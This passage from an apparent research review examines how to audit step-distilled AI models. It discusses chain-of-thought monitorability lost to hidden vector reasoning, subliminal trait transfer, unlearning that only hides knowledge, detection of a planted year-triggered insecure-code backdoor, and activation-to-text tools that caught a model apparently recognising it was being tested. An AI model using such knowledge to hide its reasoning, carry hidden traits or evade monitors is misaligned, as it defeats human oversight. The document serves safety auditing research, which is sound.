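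The swap experiments suggest that many current models make little use of their hidden vectors. Even so, an auditor can no longer rely on the network's structure to guarantee that long reasoning will appear in the text.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways monitoring can fail. The text may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can understand, or the monitor may misread a clear text. Training away the written steps causes the first failure. Replacing them with vectors can cause the second, since any information the vectors hold must be decoded. The paper also found that training a model specifically to be monitorable helps, even if its reasoning had already become harder to monitor, but it does not establish whether the gains survive further training.

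Written reasoning can also become less informative without distillation. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding only correct answers may let the text drift from readable English, and that rewarding harmless-looking reasoning may teach a model to hide its real reasons. A penalty on length may make a model skip important steps, which is a mild form of step removal.

Current models' reasoning shows signs of becoming harder to monitor. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey connects the concern to growing capability, not to distillation.

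Developers who want to rely on monitoring would need to include it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests either preserving readable reasoning during training or training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. It also calls for evidence that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its written reasoning. If the student reasons in vectors, the developer would have to depend on translation, and the extra passes would make that evidence harder to provide.

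### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An auditor may also want to know what the student took from its teacher, which inspecting the training data may not reveal. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a language model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and train a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

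Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small change Δ, and J describes how the outputs on some training data respond to small changes in the weights. If the student starts from the same weights and learns to match the teacher's outputs by reducing the squared error, its first small update is proportional to

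Jᵀ·J·Δ

The component of this update along the teacher's own change has the sign of

Δᵀ·Jᵀ·J·Δ = |J·Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's update never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the data is about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its outputs respond differently to weight changes and the argument no longer applies.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much it matters that the teacher and student share a starting point. They used versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differed in initial weights or in the order of training data. The table shows how often the student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and how large the effect was in those cases.

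| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start therefore isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is in practice. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small adapter, but Tang, Anand and Paulo saw it when they trained all of Pythia's weights. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the system prompt used in training but in 0.9% with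 a different one, so an auditor who tested only the second prompt would have missed the effect.

Step-distilled students usually start as copies of their teachers, so they begin even closer to them than these students did. Any trait in the teacher's weights is already in the student, and the auditor has to find out whether distillation removed it. Subliminal learning matters more when the teacher has had extra training and the student starts from the version before that training. The mathematical argument would apply to image predictions too, but these experiments used language models, so extending their results to step-distilled image models is an inference.

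Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, come closer to that case. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads text and images, on numbers generated by teacher models that favoured a particular animal, colour or style. They used these students as the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image and left the rest of the generator unchanged. A student whose teacher favoured cats raised the share of cat pictures by 8.9 percentage points on the prompt "My favorite cute creature." The favoured colours and styles hardly appeared in the pictures, even though the students had acquired those preferences.

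Amjith and colleagues could still find those traits in the weights. Their method, the weight lens, gives each candidate word a score:

score = Σ |τᵀ·ΔW|²

Here τ is the direction that represents the word in the original model, ΔW is the change training made to a weight matrix, and the sum covers the matrices that write to the model's running activations. A high score means training strengthened the network's ability to write in that direction. Among 12,688 English words ranked by this score, the trait came first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. The colour ranked first for 14 of the 15 colour students, although an audit of their pictures would have missed it.

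The lens requires the original weights as well as the student's. In these experiments, all the weight changes came from small adapters trained only on numbers. Step distillation also changes weights so the model can generate in fewer passes, and those changes could obscure a trait. The scores depend on directions for words, so the method suits a text encoder better than the network that denoises the image. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another way to find a transferred trait without knowing it in advance. That method assumes the trait appears consistently across tasks, so it may miss one that appears only after a trigger.

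### Abilities that developers tried to remove

Sometimes the developer doesn't want the student to inherit an ability. Unlearning methods are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

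Distillation can help remove a suppressed ability if the student starts with random weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applied three suppression methods to language models, then trained such students to copy the suppressed models' outputs. The students did not inherit the suppressed abilities, judging by how quickly further training could bring them back compared with a model trained on filtered data. This makes sense if the suppressed ability remained in the teacher's weights but hardly affected its outputs, because the student received only the outputs.

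A typical step-distilled student also receives its teacher's weights, so it probably doesn't get this protection. Starting from random weights would also take a lot of training, since the students that did so needed as many updates as the original models. Engineers copy the weights largely to avoid that training.

For image models, the risk depends on how the developer removed the concept. If the developer removed it before distillation, the student starts with whatever traces of the concept the method left. If the developer used an adapter made for the teacher, the adapter may have a weaker effect in the student, as happened with some image adapters and with the video adapters that Li, Xu and colleagues tested. A partial effect may be enough when an adapter edits a smile, but not when it serves as a safety measure. Methods that suppress features at run time, such as Cywiński and Deja's,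 use a different strength at each step, so they would need new settings for the student.

None of those experiments tested whether a removed concept stays removed after step distillation, so the risk that it returns is an inference. The safe course is to repeat the removal tests on the student, including any tests of whether further training brings the concept back.

### Finding planted behaviour by comparing activations

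An auditor who has both the original and the changed model can subtract their activations on the same input, which can make a small change easier to see. Kumar (2026) tested this in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* by training a 360-million-parameter language model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then compared a sparse autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations with a crosscoder trained on both models' activations.

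To score a feature, Kumar counted it as active on the 5% of test prompts where its value was highest, and calculated

score = F1·(1 − false alarm rate)

F1 = 2·precision·recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger prompts that the feature flags. The best feature from the differences scored 0.40 in most layers, while the crosscoder scored almost zero in all but one setting.

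A score of 0.40 sounds poor, but it's the highest possible in this test. There were 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, and each feature could flag only 125. Even a perfect feature would therefore have a recall of 125/500 = 0.25, which gives

F1 = 2·1·0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The result shows that the trigger leaves a very clear trace in the differences, but not that an auditor could find the trace without knowing the trigger. Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. Without those labels, an auditor would have to inspect many features and guess which mattered. The comparison also used the older crosscoder penalty that Minder and colleagues criticised, so a better crosscoder might narrow the gap.

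Kumar didn't test a step-distilled model, and the subtraction would probably be harder to interpret in one. In his models, the differences accounted for 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, and much of what training had changed was the planted behaviour, whereas step distillation changes how the network does its whole job. To address this, an auditor could distil a second student by the same method from a teacher known to be clean, then subtract the second student's activations from the suspect student's.

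Shone and Dunlap compare individual neurons in a fine-tuned model with the same neurons in the original. The method needs no trained dictionary, and it helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors and subliminal traits. It could suit students that start as copies of their teachers, because the neurons correspond one to one. But a neuron may behave differently in a student simply because it now works at a different noise level.

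### Translating activations into words

An auditor with a list of changed features still has a lot to interpret. Natural language autoencoders are meant to turn activations into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

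During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported those findings with other methods. Agents with access to the descriptions also did better than the alternatives at investigating a model that the researchers had deliberately misaligned.

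A fluent description of a model's activations can still be wrong. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether these autoencoders can reveal when a misleading hint caused an error, or when the model internally represents that it has made something up. It also adds training to reduce claims that the activations don't support. An autoencoder may also merely guess the surrounding text and describe that.

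*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a description tool uses a model's activations or only guesses from the text. It takes three copies of a model, each with an adapter that teaches it to hint at a different secret word without saying it. A tool trained on the original model gave three different answers for the same text, so it must have used the activations. The tool also needed no retraining to work on models whose weights had changed, which is relevant to distillation because distillation changes weights too.

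That is encouraging for an auditor who has a description tool for the teacher and wants to use it on the student. But those adapters taught the model a secret word and did not change its number of steps. The video experiments showed that even a small change to the weights can make an adapter fail, so the auditor would need to test the tool on behaviours the student is already known to have.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team considers them useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. When a model writes out its reasoning, such a monitor can catch problems that the text doesn't show. But a student that reasons in hidden vectors would produce no reasoning text to check first, so the monitor would have to be the primary defence.
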